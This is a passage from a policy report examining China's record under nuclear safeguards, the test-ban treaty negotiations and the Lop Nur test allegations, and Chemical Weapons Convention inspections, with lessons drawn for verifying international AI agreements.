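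China has since encouraged other countries to accept broader safeguards than it accepted itself. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) supports making both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol universal. All five nuclear-weapon states have called for wider use of the protocol, which has irritated some governments that already accept comprehensive safeguards and consider the extra duties unnecessary.

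### What the IAEA learns from China's reports

Uribe and colleagues judge that China's Additional Protocol is more useful as a statement of cooperation than as a source of information, because China's partners often report the same dealings. They may undervalue this duplication. If China declares that it sold equipment to a country and the buyer doesn't declare the purchase, the IAEA has a discrepancy to investigate.

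China's declarations matter more when the other country has no Additional Protocol of its own, because China may be able to give the IAEA information that the agency would not otherwise get. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists eight states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun negotiating a protocol by October 2024, including Pakistan and Syria. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but the NPT does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state, so Chinese cooperation with it should fall within the reporting duty.

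A similar arrangement for AI would have China report the advanced chips or computing services it supplied abroad, while its own data centres stayed closed to inspectors. The protocol suggests that Beijing could accept this fairly readily. The reports would help inspectors trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading to other countries, but would reveal very little about the models that Chinese companies trained at home.

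### Plutonium reports that stopped

China also used to publish figures on its civilian plutonium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use. Once a reprocessing plant separates it from the fuel, it can go into new fuel or a bomb, so other governments want to know how much a country holds and why.

On 1 December 1997 China sent the IAEA a note on its plutonium policy. The IAEA's *中国关于钚管理政策的信函* (2017) cites this note as the origin of China's plutonium reports. The note accompanied guidelines that Britain, Russia, the United States and several other countries also adopted. Each country promised to publish a yearly figure for civilian plutonium that it had separated but not yet used in a reactor. The IAEA circulates the figures as INFCIRC/549 but does not send inspectors to check them.

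The stocks of separated civilian plutonium that China declared were small. It first declared any for the end of 2010, when it had 13.8 kilograms, and the stock had grown to 40.9 kilograms by the end of 2016, according to *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so the 2016 stock could be enough for about five. At the end of 2017, Britain held 136.1 tonnes, including some that belonged to other countries, and Russia owned 59 tonnes, according to the panel's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018).

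China's last known report, sent on 18 September 2017, covers its 2016 plutonium stock. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) describes the report as "in keeping with its commitment" under the guidelines. China sent no reports for 2017 to 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, and no later one appears to have come out by 2026. The guidelines are not a treaty, so China broke no binding rule, but it did stop reporting after promising to do so.

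### Fast reactors and reprocessing

The reports lapsed just as China's plutonium was becoming more important. China had stopped making plutonium for weapons by about the end of the 1980s. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, Vice Premier Li Peng announced a plan in 1987 to end military reprocessing at one of China's main plants and build a civilian facility. China now wants to separate plutonium from the used fuel of its power stations, mix it with uranium and burn it in fast reactors. It had 57 power reactors operating in October 2025, so it has a plausible commercial reason to want more energy from its uranium.

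A fast reactor can produce more plutonium than it consumes. Operators surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium, some of which absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. If they remove the blanket early enough, the plutonium is of the grade weapon designers prefer. The same reactor could therefore serve a power company and a weapons programme, and a visitor would struggle to tell from its appearance which one it supplied.

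China is building two such reactors, called CFR-600s, with Russian help on an island off Fujian province. Construction of the first began in 2017, the year of the last plutonium report. The first reactor was due to start producing electricity in late 2023 and the second in 2026, according to a US Air Force think tank study described by The Washington Times (2024).

Two former US officials estimate in New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile* that the two reactors could provide 1,440 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts China's existing weapon-grade stock at 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6, so the reactors could increase it by about half. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation calculates that plutonium from civilian plants could supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s. Its calculation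 ignores the political risks of using the plants this way, so the figures are estimates of what might be possible rather than what is likely.

The Japan Times (2023) reported that US intelligence officials expected the first reactor to help China increase its warheads as much as fourfold within 12 years. Pavel Podvig, an analyst at UNIDIR, told the newspaper that the programme could well be purely civilian, but that the missing reports made him nervous. His caution seems right. Being able to make plutonium is not evidence that China has decided to put it in weapons, and China's civilian plan predates its present rivalry with the United States. But the government has withheld the information that would make the civilian explanation easier to believe.

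Yearly reports would have given outsiders a figure to compare with the likely output of China's reprocessing plants. If a plant seemed able to separate a tonne a year but the declared stock barely rose, other governments could have asked where the rest had gone. The reports would not have been conclusive, because they left out military plutonium and nobody checked them. Reporting revealed little when China had only a few dozen kilograms, but it would reveal much more once the fast reactors and new reprocessing plants were running.

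China's agreements with Russia limit the CFR-600s to peaceful use, but *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Institute for Science and International Security, argues that these terms are less well verified than the conditions the United States places on nuclear trade with China. Enforcement would fall to Russia, which might not notice a diversion or might not want to risk its other nuclear business by complaining. IAEA safeguards would offer a better check, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned no fast reactor in its April 2026 account of the facilities China had offered for safeguards.

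China does not seem to have explained publicly why the reports stopped. Its ministry said in the same 2026 document that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and gradual, according to each state's security situation, and that too much of it can undermine stability. That view would justify withholding almost any figure. It is also hard to reconcile with China's frequent complaints about large plutonium stocks in other countries, and the former US officials call these complaints hypocritical. China most likely stopped reporting to keep the size of its future plutonium supply uncertain while it expanded its nuclear forces, though the main evidence for this is the timing.

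The lapse shows a risk in any AI agreement that relies on voluntary declarations. A government might report its training runs while they are small and stop when the figures begin to reveal an important capability, as China did with plutonium. If reporting were binding, stopping would at least be a breach that other governments could challenge.

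## The nuclear test ban: on-site inspection, monitoring stations and disputed tests

Other governments had written most of the nuclear safeguards rules before China accepted any of them, but China took part in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) from their start in January 1994 to their end in August 1996. This was the first major disarmament negotiation it had seen through, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary by Stanford University's research centre CISAC of the Chinese negotiator Zou Yunhua's account. The talks are therefore good evidence of what inspection rules China wants when it can help write them.

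The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System, monitors for them. Seismic stations record tremors, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the ocean, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty also lets a state request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, in which a team searches the area for evidence of an explosion. The CTBTO, the test-ban organisation in Vienna, already runs the sensors, but it cannot send inspectors until the treaty enters into force.

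### China's objections to on-site inspection

China wanted to go on testing and helped to prevent any agreement on a test-ban treaty before 1996, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that reported on the talks. But in October 1993 it had promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996, and it kept to that date. It carried out its forty-fifth and last declared test on 29 July 1996, the day the negotiators returned to Geneva for their final session, and began a moratorium the next day.

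In Zou's account, China held out towards the end of the negotiations for protection against abuse of on-site inspections and for every state capable of testing to join before the treaty took effect.

Inspectors would look for some evidence that fades quickly, such as aftershocks and radioactive xenon gas, and some that lasts, such as underground cavities and rubble. The United States, Britain and France wanted inspectors to arrive quickly. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, China proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation and up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Much of the short-lived evidence would probably have disappeared before inspectors arrived. Under this proposal, a first inspection could last up to 15 days and a second up to 30, and each would need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council.

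China feared that other states would use inspections to spy on it and interfere in its affairs. India, Israel and Pakistan also wanted inspection to be a last resort. Israel, a close partner of the United States, worried that hostile neighbours would use the test-ban treaty to gain access to its nuclear facility at Dimona. China's caution was therefore typical of states with nuclear secrets and powerful or hostile rivals.

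The sharpest dispute was over national technical means, such as a state's own satellites. American negotiators wanted states to be able to use any kind of information to support an inspection request. They cited Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme as proof that an international system could miss things. China replied that only a few countries owned such equipment and that they chose whom to watch. It also claimed to have been a victim of false American intelligence. In September 1995 it ruled out any inspection based on national technical means.

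As an alternative, China proposed that the shared network include satellites paid for by all the members and about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive, and some experts expected lightning to set off false alarms on the pulse sensors. China eventually dropped both ideas, but they were consistent with its objection, which was less to close technical monitoring than to monitoring that its rivals controlled.

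China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, described the changes in his government's position in a speech on 1 August 1996, printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996). China now agreed that "purely technical" national means could play a supplementary part in triggering an inspection. It also accepted flights over the inspection area for the first time and, at least for the time being, stopped insisting on an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions.

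Sha still refused to let anyone use information from spies. He wanted all members to know which technical means could supply evidence, and he wanted any inspection request about an underground explosion to include seismic data that distinguished it from an earthquake. Similar conditions in an AI agreement would rule out a secret tip from an engineer, which might be the best evidence of a hidden training run. They would also be harder to meet than under the test ban, because a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre.

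### Thirty votes out of 51

The 51-member Executive Council would decide on each inspection request. The United States first wanted inspections to go ahead unless two-thirds of the council voted to stop them. The chemical weapons treaty similarly lets a challenge inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. China wanted each inspection to require a two-thirds vote in favour.

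Sha argued that the two treaties called for different rules because nuclear explosions "are not silent activities". Remote sensors could detect them and much of the evidence would last, so the council had time to deliberate. He also said that China could not have inspectors coming and going "like international tourists".

The Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed that a simple majority of the council could approve an on-site inspection. China announced that it would not sign on those terms. The United States had been urging everyone to leave Ramaker's draft alone, but it agreed to negotiate because it did not want to lose China. The two governments settled on at least 30 votes in favour, close to the three-fifths that Britain, France and Russia had already indicated they could accept. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to the draft. It infuriated India,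 whose proposals the other governments had declined to reopen.

Only votes in favour count, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 22 members withhold support, at most 29 can vote yes and the request fails.

| Rule, for a council of 51 | Votes in favour needed | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| First American proposal | None | 34, all voting against |
| Ramaker's draft | 26 | 26 |
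| Final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| China's original demand | 34 | 18 |

Blocking an inspection could be easier still, because the treaty text published by the CTBTO lets the accusing and accused states take part in the council's debate only "without voting". If both held seats, 49 members could vote, and 20 of them could block the inspection.

China worried that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the council. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, and Eastern Europe has seven. If the United States held one of these seats and requested an inspection, the request would still need 14 votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, even if the other 16 members all supported it. No state has a veto, so China could not stop an inspection alone, but it would have a fair chance of finding enough governments unwilling to take sides.

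China was less successful in negotiating the grounds for requesting an inspection. Under the final text, a state may rely on the shared sensors, on its own technical means or on both, and 30 votes are enough in every case. Negotiators understood the wording to exclude espionage, because the information must be technical and obtained consistently with international law. Sha had offered a sliding scale as one way out of the deadlock, under which a request would have needed 26 votes if it was based only on the shared sensors, 30 if it combined the two sources and 34 if it was based only on national means.

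In that offer, China was willing to make inspection easier when the evidence came from shared instruments. It still wanted a vote, though, and Sha welcomed the removal of automatic inspections from the draft. So China would probably resist an AI inspection system in which unusual readings at a data centre triggered a visit without a political decision, but it might accept a lower voting threshold for readings from shared equipment.

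### What happens after a vote

The council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request. If it approves, the team should reach the site within about a week of the request. The team may stay for 60 days, which can be extended by up to 70. It reports within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council votes to end it. Drilling needs a separate majority vote.

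Under the treaty's managed access rules, a host can close off part of the inspection area but must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. The host can also refuse an observer sent by the accusing state, but the inspection report will record the refusal. If a state files an abusive request, the council can make it pay the costs or suspend its right to request inspections.

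China's main protection comes before an inspection starts, because only 22 council members are needed to keep inspectors out, but a majority of the council is needed to stop them once they have arrived.

The treaty does not provide for routine visits to old test sites. Australia and Canada suggested special openness measures for these sites, but China and the other nuclear-weapon states opposed them.

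### Signed but not ratified

China signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and was the second country to do so, after the United States. According to Zou, it signed because it wanted a peaceful setting for economic growth, wished to keep up with the trend towards arms control, and already had a nuclear force that it considered effective. This is an insider's favourable explanation, but the last point is persuasive, because a government gives up less by accepting a test ban once it has weapons it is satisfied with.

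The treaty can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, including the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan. China, Russia, Britain, Egypt and Pakistan supported a strict rule of this kind, while many other governments wanted a more flexible one. India had already made clear that it would not sign. China therefore helped write a condition that allows any one of these 44 states to keep the whole inspection system from starting.

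By February 2026, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it still lacked ratification from nine of the 44 states it needs to enter into force: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified, but its parliament voted in October 2023 to revoke the ratification. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, called the decision deeply regrettable (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2023).

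China's official position has hardly changed. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), the government promised to "continue to promote the ratification". The ministry repeated in April 2026 that it supported the treaty's early entry into force and had made significant progress in preparing for it at home. Neither statement explains why ratification has taken so long.

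Sha (2014), the former chief negotiator, was more direct and blamed American behaviour in *US can untie the nuclear knot*. He wrote that the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests to China's 45 and had pressed other countries to stop testing, but that its Senate then refused to ratify the treaty. He was sure that China would follow if the United States ratified.

This was his personal opinion and did not bind the government. It is plausible, though, because China's ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force, and China would lose something it could offer in return for American ratification. Waiting also keeps inspectors away and makes it easier for China to resume testing if the United States does. Nobody can tell which motive matters more unless Washington ratifies. An AI agreement that needed approval from both countries' legislatures could stall in the same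 way, with each government citing the other's delay.

### Eleven stations and a laboratory

China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and one laboratory that analyses radioactive samples. The CTBTO certifies a station after checking that it meets the technical requirements and sends reliable data to Vienna. Five of the 12 facilities had certificates in November 2023, when the CTBTO listed them. The foreign ministry's April 2026 account shows some progress since then.

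| Facility | Type | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Guangzhou and Lanzhou | Radionuclide stations | Certified |
| Hailar and Lanzhou | Primary seismic stations | Certified |
| Kunming | Infrasound station | Certified in August 2025 |
| Xi'an and Shanghai | Auxiliary seismic stations | Certification began in October 2025 |
| Two others, one of them in Kunming | Auxiliary seismic stations | Built, not listed as certified |
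| Beijing | Infrasound station | Site not yet chosen |
| Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Built, working towards certification |

Six of China's 12 facilities therefore have certificates, compared with 307 of 337 in the network as a whole, or about 91%.

China was slower still to share its data. By August 2013 it had installed or nearly installed ten stations, at a cost of about $11 million, but none was connected to the data centre in Vienna, according to the CTBTO's *China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013). By then, about 85% of the worldwide network was sending data. The CTBTO had spent two years discussing "technical and other issues" with the Chinese authorities. The military's armaments department oversaw the cooperation, which may help explain China's caution. That month the two sides agreed that the stations would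 start sending data, and Chinese station managers went to Vienna for training. One hoped to move the stations into the testing phase that comes before certification, according to the CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*.

The Kunming infrasound station received its certificate 12 years after the head of the CTBTO attended a ceremony for its installation in August 2013. The Beijing infrasound station is still not in place, which leaves China with ten of its 11 stations, the same number as in 2013.

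China has been more forthcoming with money and expertise. Its foreign ministry says China has been the second-largest contributor to the CTBTO's budget since 2020 and pays in full and on time. China also gave the CTBTO two Chinese-made detectors for radioactive gases to use in a large inspection exercise in Jordan in 2014, and hosted an on-site inspection workshop in Yangzhou.

The record since 2023 is encouraging, and Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reported Floyd's praise for it during his visit that October. But certification depends on China's continued cooperation. Chinese organisations operate the stations, and until the treaty enters into force, China has no binding duty under it to keep sending data. AI monitoring would have the same weakness if a state agreed to install sensors in its data centres but kept control of the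 connection.

### The allegations about Lop Nur

China's nuclear test site is at Lop Nur, in western Xinjiang. In August 2019 the US State Department expressed concern about work there and wrote that China had probably carried out several weapon-related "tests or experiments" in 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The department did not conclude that China had broken the treaty.

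In June 2020 the department gave more detail, which the defence news site TWZ quotes in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The department said China seemed to be preparing to use the site all year round, was digging extensively and was using chambers designed to contain explosions. It also accused China of frequently blocking data from its monitoring stations, and said all this raised concerns about whether China was keeping to the "zero yield" standard.

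Zero yield means that an experiment must not produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Weapon designers can still learn much below that limit by using conventional explosives to compress small amounts of nuclear material. Digging and containment chambers could serve such lawful experiments as well as forbidden ones. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the United States once proposed allowing experiments with very small nuclear yields.

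On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, went much further, telling the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said one test took place on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its force reaches the surrounding rock and distant seismometers record a weaker signal.

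Later that month another official, Christopher Yeaw, described some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion and that the data did not fit mining, according to *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* in The Annapurna Express.

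China rejects the accusation. Orda.kz's *Earthquake Recorded in Kazakhstan in 2020 May Have Been China's Nuclear Test* reported that Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusation "political manipulation" aimed at nuclear hegemony and said that China had not tested since 1996. The foreign ministry said in April that China had done nothing contrary to the treaty.

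### What the sensors could show

The CTBTO's network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Some of the tests that DiNanno described would fall below this threshold. The CTBTO's first response to his speech, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), reported that the sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

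Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart and both far below the 500-tonne level. The organisation could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, because a sensor can detect a tremor that is too weak to identify, but the statements do not quite match Yeaw's account of one explosion. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, though estimates for such weak signals may be imprecise.

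Satellite images have not settled the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But they note that China could have used another part of this large site, or tested in the tunnels without leaving visible traces. An earthquake database lists a magnitude 4.1 event on the day of the alleged test, but it was about 200 kilometres away and unlikely to be connected.

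*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, by the seismologist Kitov (2026), lists three possibilities: the explosion was too weak for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no explosion. The public evidence does not rule out any of them.

Both governments have motives that call for caution. China has far less test data than the United States and may want smaller or lower-yield warheads, so secret tests could be useful to it. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that a safety experiment might have produced a nuclear yield by accident. President Trump, for his part, had already said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. The Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing* noted that the accusation came in the week the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty expired, when his administration wanted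 to draw China into a new one. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence than they have published, but no other government had confirmed the claim by mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) from PISM, a Polish research institute. The public evidence shows that small tremors occurred and that China's test site was busy, but it does not establish that China carried out a nuclear test.

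### Why no inspection can settle the dispute

An on-site inspection might still find evidence of a nuclear test in 2020. Xenon and aftershocks would be long gone, but a cavity, broken rock and radioactivity could remain underground, and inspectors could drill for samples. Sha argued in 1996 that the council need not rush because such evidence lasts.

However, the treaty is not in force, so there is no council to vote and no inspectors have a right to enter China. Even if the missing states ratified tomorrow, the 2020 case would probably fall outside the treaty, because an inspection is meant to establish whether a state has violated the ban, and the ban was not yet binding in 2020.

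The case also shows a weakness in the argument for a high voting threshold. Sha assumed that sensors would give convincing evidence of any real explosion, and that responsible members would therefore approve an inspection quickly. But a small, muffled explosion would leave weak or ambiguous data, and the accuser would have to rely on the national intelligence that China distrusts. With the evidence now public, the United States might well struggle to get 30 votes for an inspection.

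On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) linked the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that China is accused of.

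The United States and China have also been quietly discussing China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. A CNN source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said that China had raised the idea first and that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Visits to laboratories would not reveal what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. But if the source is right, China is willing at least to discuss letting American officials into sensitive nuclear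 sites, provided its own officials get the same access.

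## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspectors inside Chinese industry

China has opened more of its territory to inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) than under any nuclear agreement. The treaty bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to verify compliance. China signed in January 1993. A few months later, before the treaty took effect, the United States accused a Chinese ship of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons, which gave China an early experience of inspection prompted by suspicion.

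### The search of the *Yinhe*

US intelligence reported in July 1993 that the container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The suspected chemicals were thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, used to make nerve gas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993).

*Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) excerpts an interview in which John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the State Department, described the affair. American officials first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether selling such a chemical to Iran would break Chinese law, and learned that it would. They waited to make the accusation until the ship had left Chinese ports, because the CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence.

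China denied that the chemicals were on board, and American warships and aircraft shadowed the *Yinhe* towards the Persian Gulf. The two sides disagree about who delayed a search. China said it had proposed a third-party inspection on 4 August and that Washington at first refused, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *The Yinhe Incident* (2008). Tkacik recalled China refusing to let anyone inspect a sovereign ship. The *Yinhe* eventually docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi, Chinese and American officials spent ten days opening its 782 containers, about two dozen of which the Americans had suspected. The Americans went straight to the container they most wanted to see, which Tkacik said held toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods.

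Representatives of all three governments certified that the ship carried no chemical weapons cargo. Washington refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on several sources that all proved wrong. Some American officials suspected that China had planted the information to embarrass them, but Tkacik said they could never establish whether it was a trap or bad luck.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry immediately connected the case to the new treaty, pointing out that the CWC's verification system did not yet exist and accusing the United States of acting as a "self-styled world cop". From then on, according to Tkacik, Chinese officials brought up the *Yinhe* to dismiss American intelligence. Sha Zukang led the Chinese team at Dammam, which may help explain his resistance to foreign intelligence in the later test-ban talks.

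Yet the search also served China well. A neutral government directed it, the inspectors knew which two chemicals to look for, and a signed report cleared the ship after weeks of Chinese denials had failed to do so. China's lasting complaint was about the accusation and the naval pursuit. A State Department spokesman thanked China for submitting openly to the inspection.

### Signing, ratifying and declaring a past programme

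The *Yinhe* incident strengthened China's existing fear that inspections could be abused. When it signed the CWC that January, China had declared that states should not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. The United States had proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time in 1984, but by 1991 it had grown worried about its own secret sites and wanted more protection for the inspected country. The final treaty kept challenge inspections and added managed access.

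China accepted this compromise but kept asking for penalties for abuse. Its *Position Paper* (2003) called challenge inspection an important part of the system, with a "unique role" in deterring violations. It also called for states that abused the right to face political, legal and economic consequences, and recommended consultation to clear up doubts without a confrontation.

China's legislature approved the treaty in 1996, and the government completed ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. China may have been waiting for the United States, as it still seems to be with the test ban, or it may have wanted to be a member from the start.

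The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview* reports that when China joined the convention, it declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme, which it says it has dismantled. The treaty requires members to declare any plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946, and to destroy or convert it under OPCW inspection. China has never accepted a comparable duty to account for its nuclear weapons programme.

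Several things made the CWC easier for China to accept. The treaty gives no group of states special rights, so China could not call it discriminatory, as it had the NPT. China also had nuclear weapons for deterrence and little need for chemical ones. And its chemical companies had a commercial reason to want China in the treaty, which barred members from trading the more sensitive industrial chemicals with non-members from 2000.

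### How China prepares its factories

The CWC sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapon agents such as sarin, and other chemicals with few uses besides weapons. Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients that have some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as thionyl chloride. Members must also declare many ordinary plants that make organic chemicals, because someone could convert their equipment to make weapons.

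For 2022 China declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). Those 1,390 made up about 28% of the world's inspectable sites. Companies enter their data in an online system, and the national authority sends the OPCW a yearly declaration.

Seventeen government bodies coordinate the work, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs it from day to day. Provinces have their own offices, as do cities and counties with large chemical industries. Companies need permits to make, import or export controlled chemicals and to build plants for them.

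A company that makes hundreds of products can find it difficult to decide what to declare. In 2018 China compiled a catalogue of around 9,000 organic chemicals, listing the name, formula, main use and declaration code of each. It checked the entries with the OPCW, published the catalogue in 2019 and lets anyone download it, according to a position paper on industry verification by the People's Republic of China (2023). Officials also train companies and local governments to receive inspectors.

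An AI agreement would need a similar system, including an agreed definition of a training run and a way for companies to report their chips. China has shown it can build this kind of system across a large, scattered industry. It has probably also benefited, since Beijing can use the same permits and reports to see what its own companies are making.

### More than 726 inspections

By July 2025 China had received more than 726 OPCW inspections, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025). Of the 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Most of the rest concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, rather than China's own conduct.

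China had received more than 540 industry inspections by March 2026, more than any other country. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, told the OPCW's Executive Council that these inspections had left no outstanding issues. The claim is plausible, but it comes from China and cannot be checked against reports on individual plants, which the OPCW does not publish. It also covers only the sites that inspectors visited.

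China received 33 industry inspections a year for three years running, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025). With about 1,390 sites open to inspection, that is one site in 42 each year. The treaty itself keeps the number low. For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants, the most inspections a country can receive in a year is:

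limit = 3 + 5% of the declared sites of these types, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections. The percentage rule would allow 73 for a country with 1,400 sites, but the limit of 20 applies instead. Because of its size, China receives the most inspections of any country, but inspectors are unlikely to visit any particular plant there.

Inspectors have also entered at least one Chinese military institution. The treaty lets each member make tiny amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals at a single small facility, mainly to test masks, antidotes and other protection. China's is at the Institute of Chemical Defence of the Academy of Military Sciences. The OPCW made a technical visit there in June 2019, and China received one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022. By contrast, China lists only civilian facilities under its nuclear safeguards agreement.

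### An inspection from notice to report

The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect. It selects Schedule 2 plants by risk, and picks Schedule 3 and ordinary plants partly at random, with weights that spread inspections among countries. The host cannot avoid a visit by removing a plant from the list, which China can do under its nuclear agreement.

| Type of plant | Minimum notice before inspectors reach the site | Normal limit on the inspection |
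|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | 120 hours | 24 hours |

When the OPCW selects a Chinese plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, the inspectors fly to an agreed point of entry, and Chinese officials escort them to the plant. Managers brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the work and the safety rules. The team then tours the places where the chemical might be, such as storage tanks, reaction vessels, pipes and waste treatment areas. It compares production records with China's declaration and looks for signs that the plant has made Schedule 1 chemicals or diverted Schedule 2 ones.

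The team can ask for samples, which the plant's staff normally take while the inspectors watch. Sampling worries companies because a full chemical analysis could reveal a secret recipe. The OPCW can therefore run its instruments in a "closed" mode, in which the software looks for chemicals on the treaty's lists and does not display the others. It used both open and closed modes in a trial of 13 inspections in 13 countries between September 2006 and March 2008. The OPCW's *关于附表 2 取样和分析启动期的报告* (2008) records that none of the plants was found to be handling undeclared scheduled chemicals and that sampling added about €15,000 to the cost of each visit.

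Other rules also protect trade secrets. If inspectors want a photograph, the host's staff take it. The host can mark information as confidential, and the OPCW must then restrict who sees it. At ordinary organic chemical plants, the host can use managed access to keep inspectors away from sensitive equipment.

The inspection team discusses its preliminary findings with the host within 24 hours of finishing. It writes a factual report within ten days. The host can add comments before the report goes to the OPCW's Director-General, no later than 30 days after the inspection. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the host for clarification and can take the matter to the Executive Council.

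Closed-mode sampling is probably the convention's most useful precedent for AI. An inspector might run software that reports whether a data centre has carried out a forbidden type of computation, without displaying the model or its data. But a chemical instrument compares a sample with a list of known substances, and nobody has an equivalent list of dangerous computations.

### How China would change the inspections

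China has long argued that inspectors should concentrate on stored and abandoned chemical weapons, then on Schedule 1, 2 and 3 plants in that order, and on ordinary plants last. China's *Position Paper* (2008) called for members to agree by consensus before the OPCW changed how it chose ordinary plants to inspect, which would have given China a veto.

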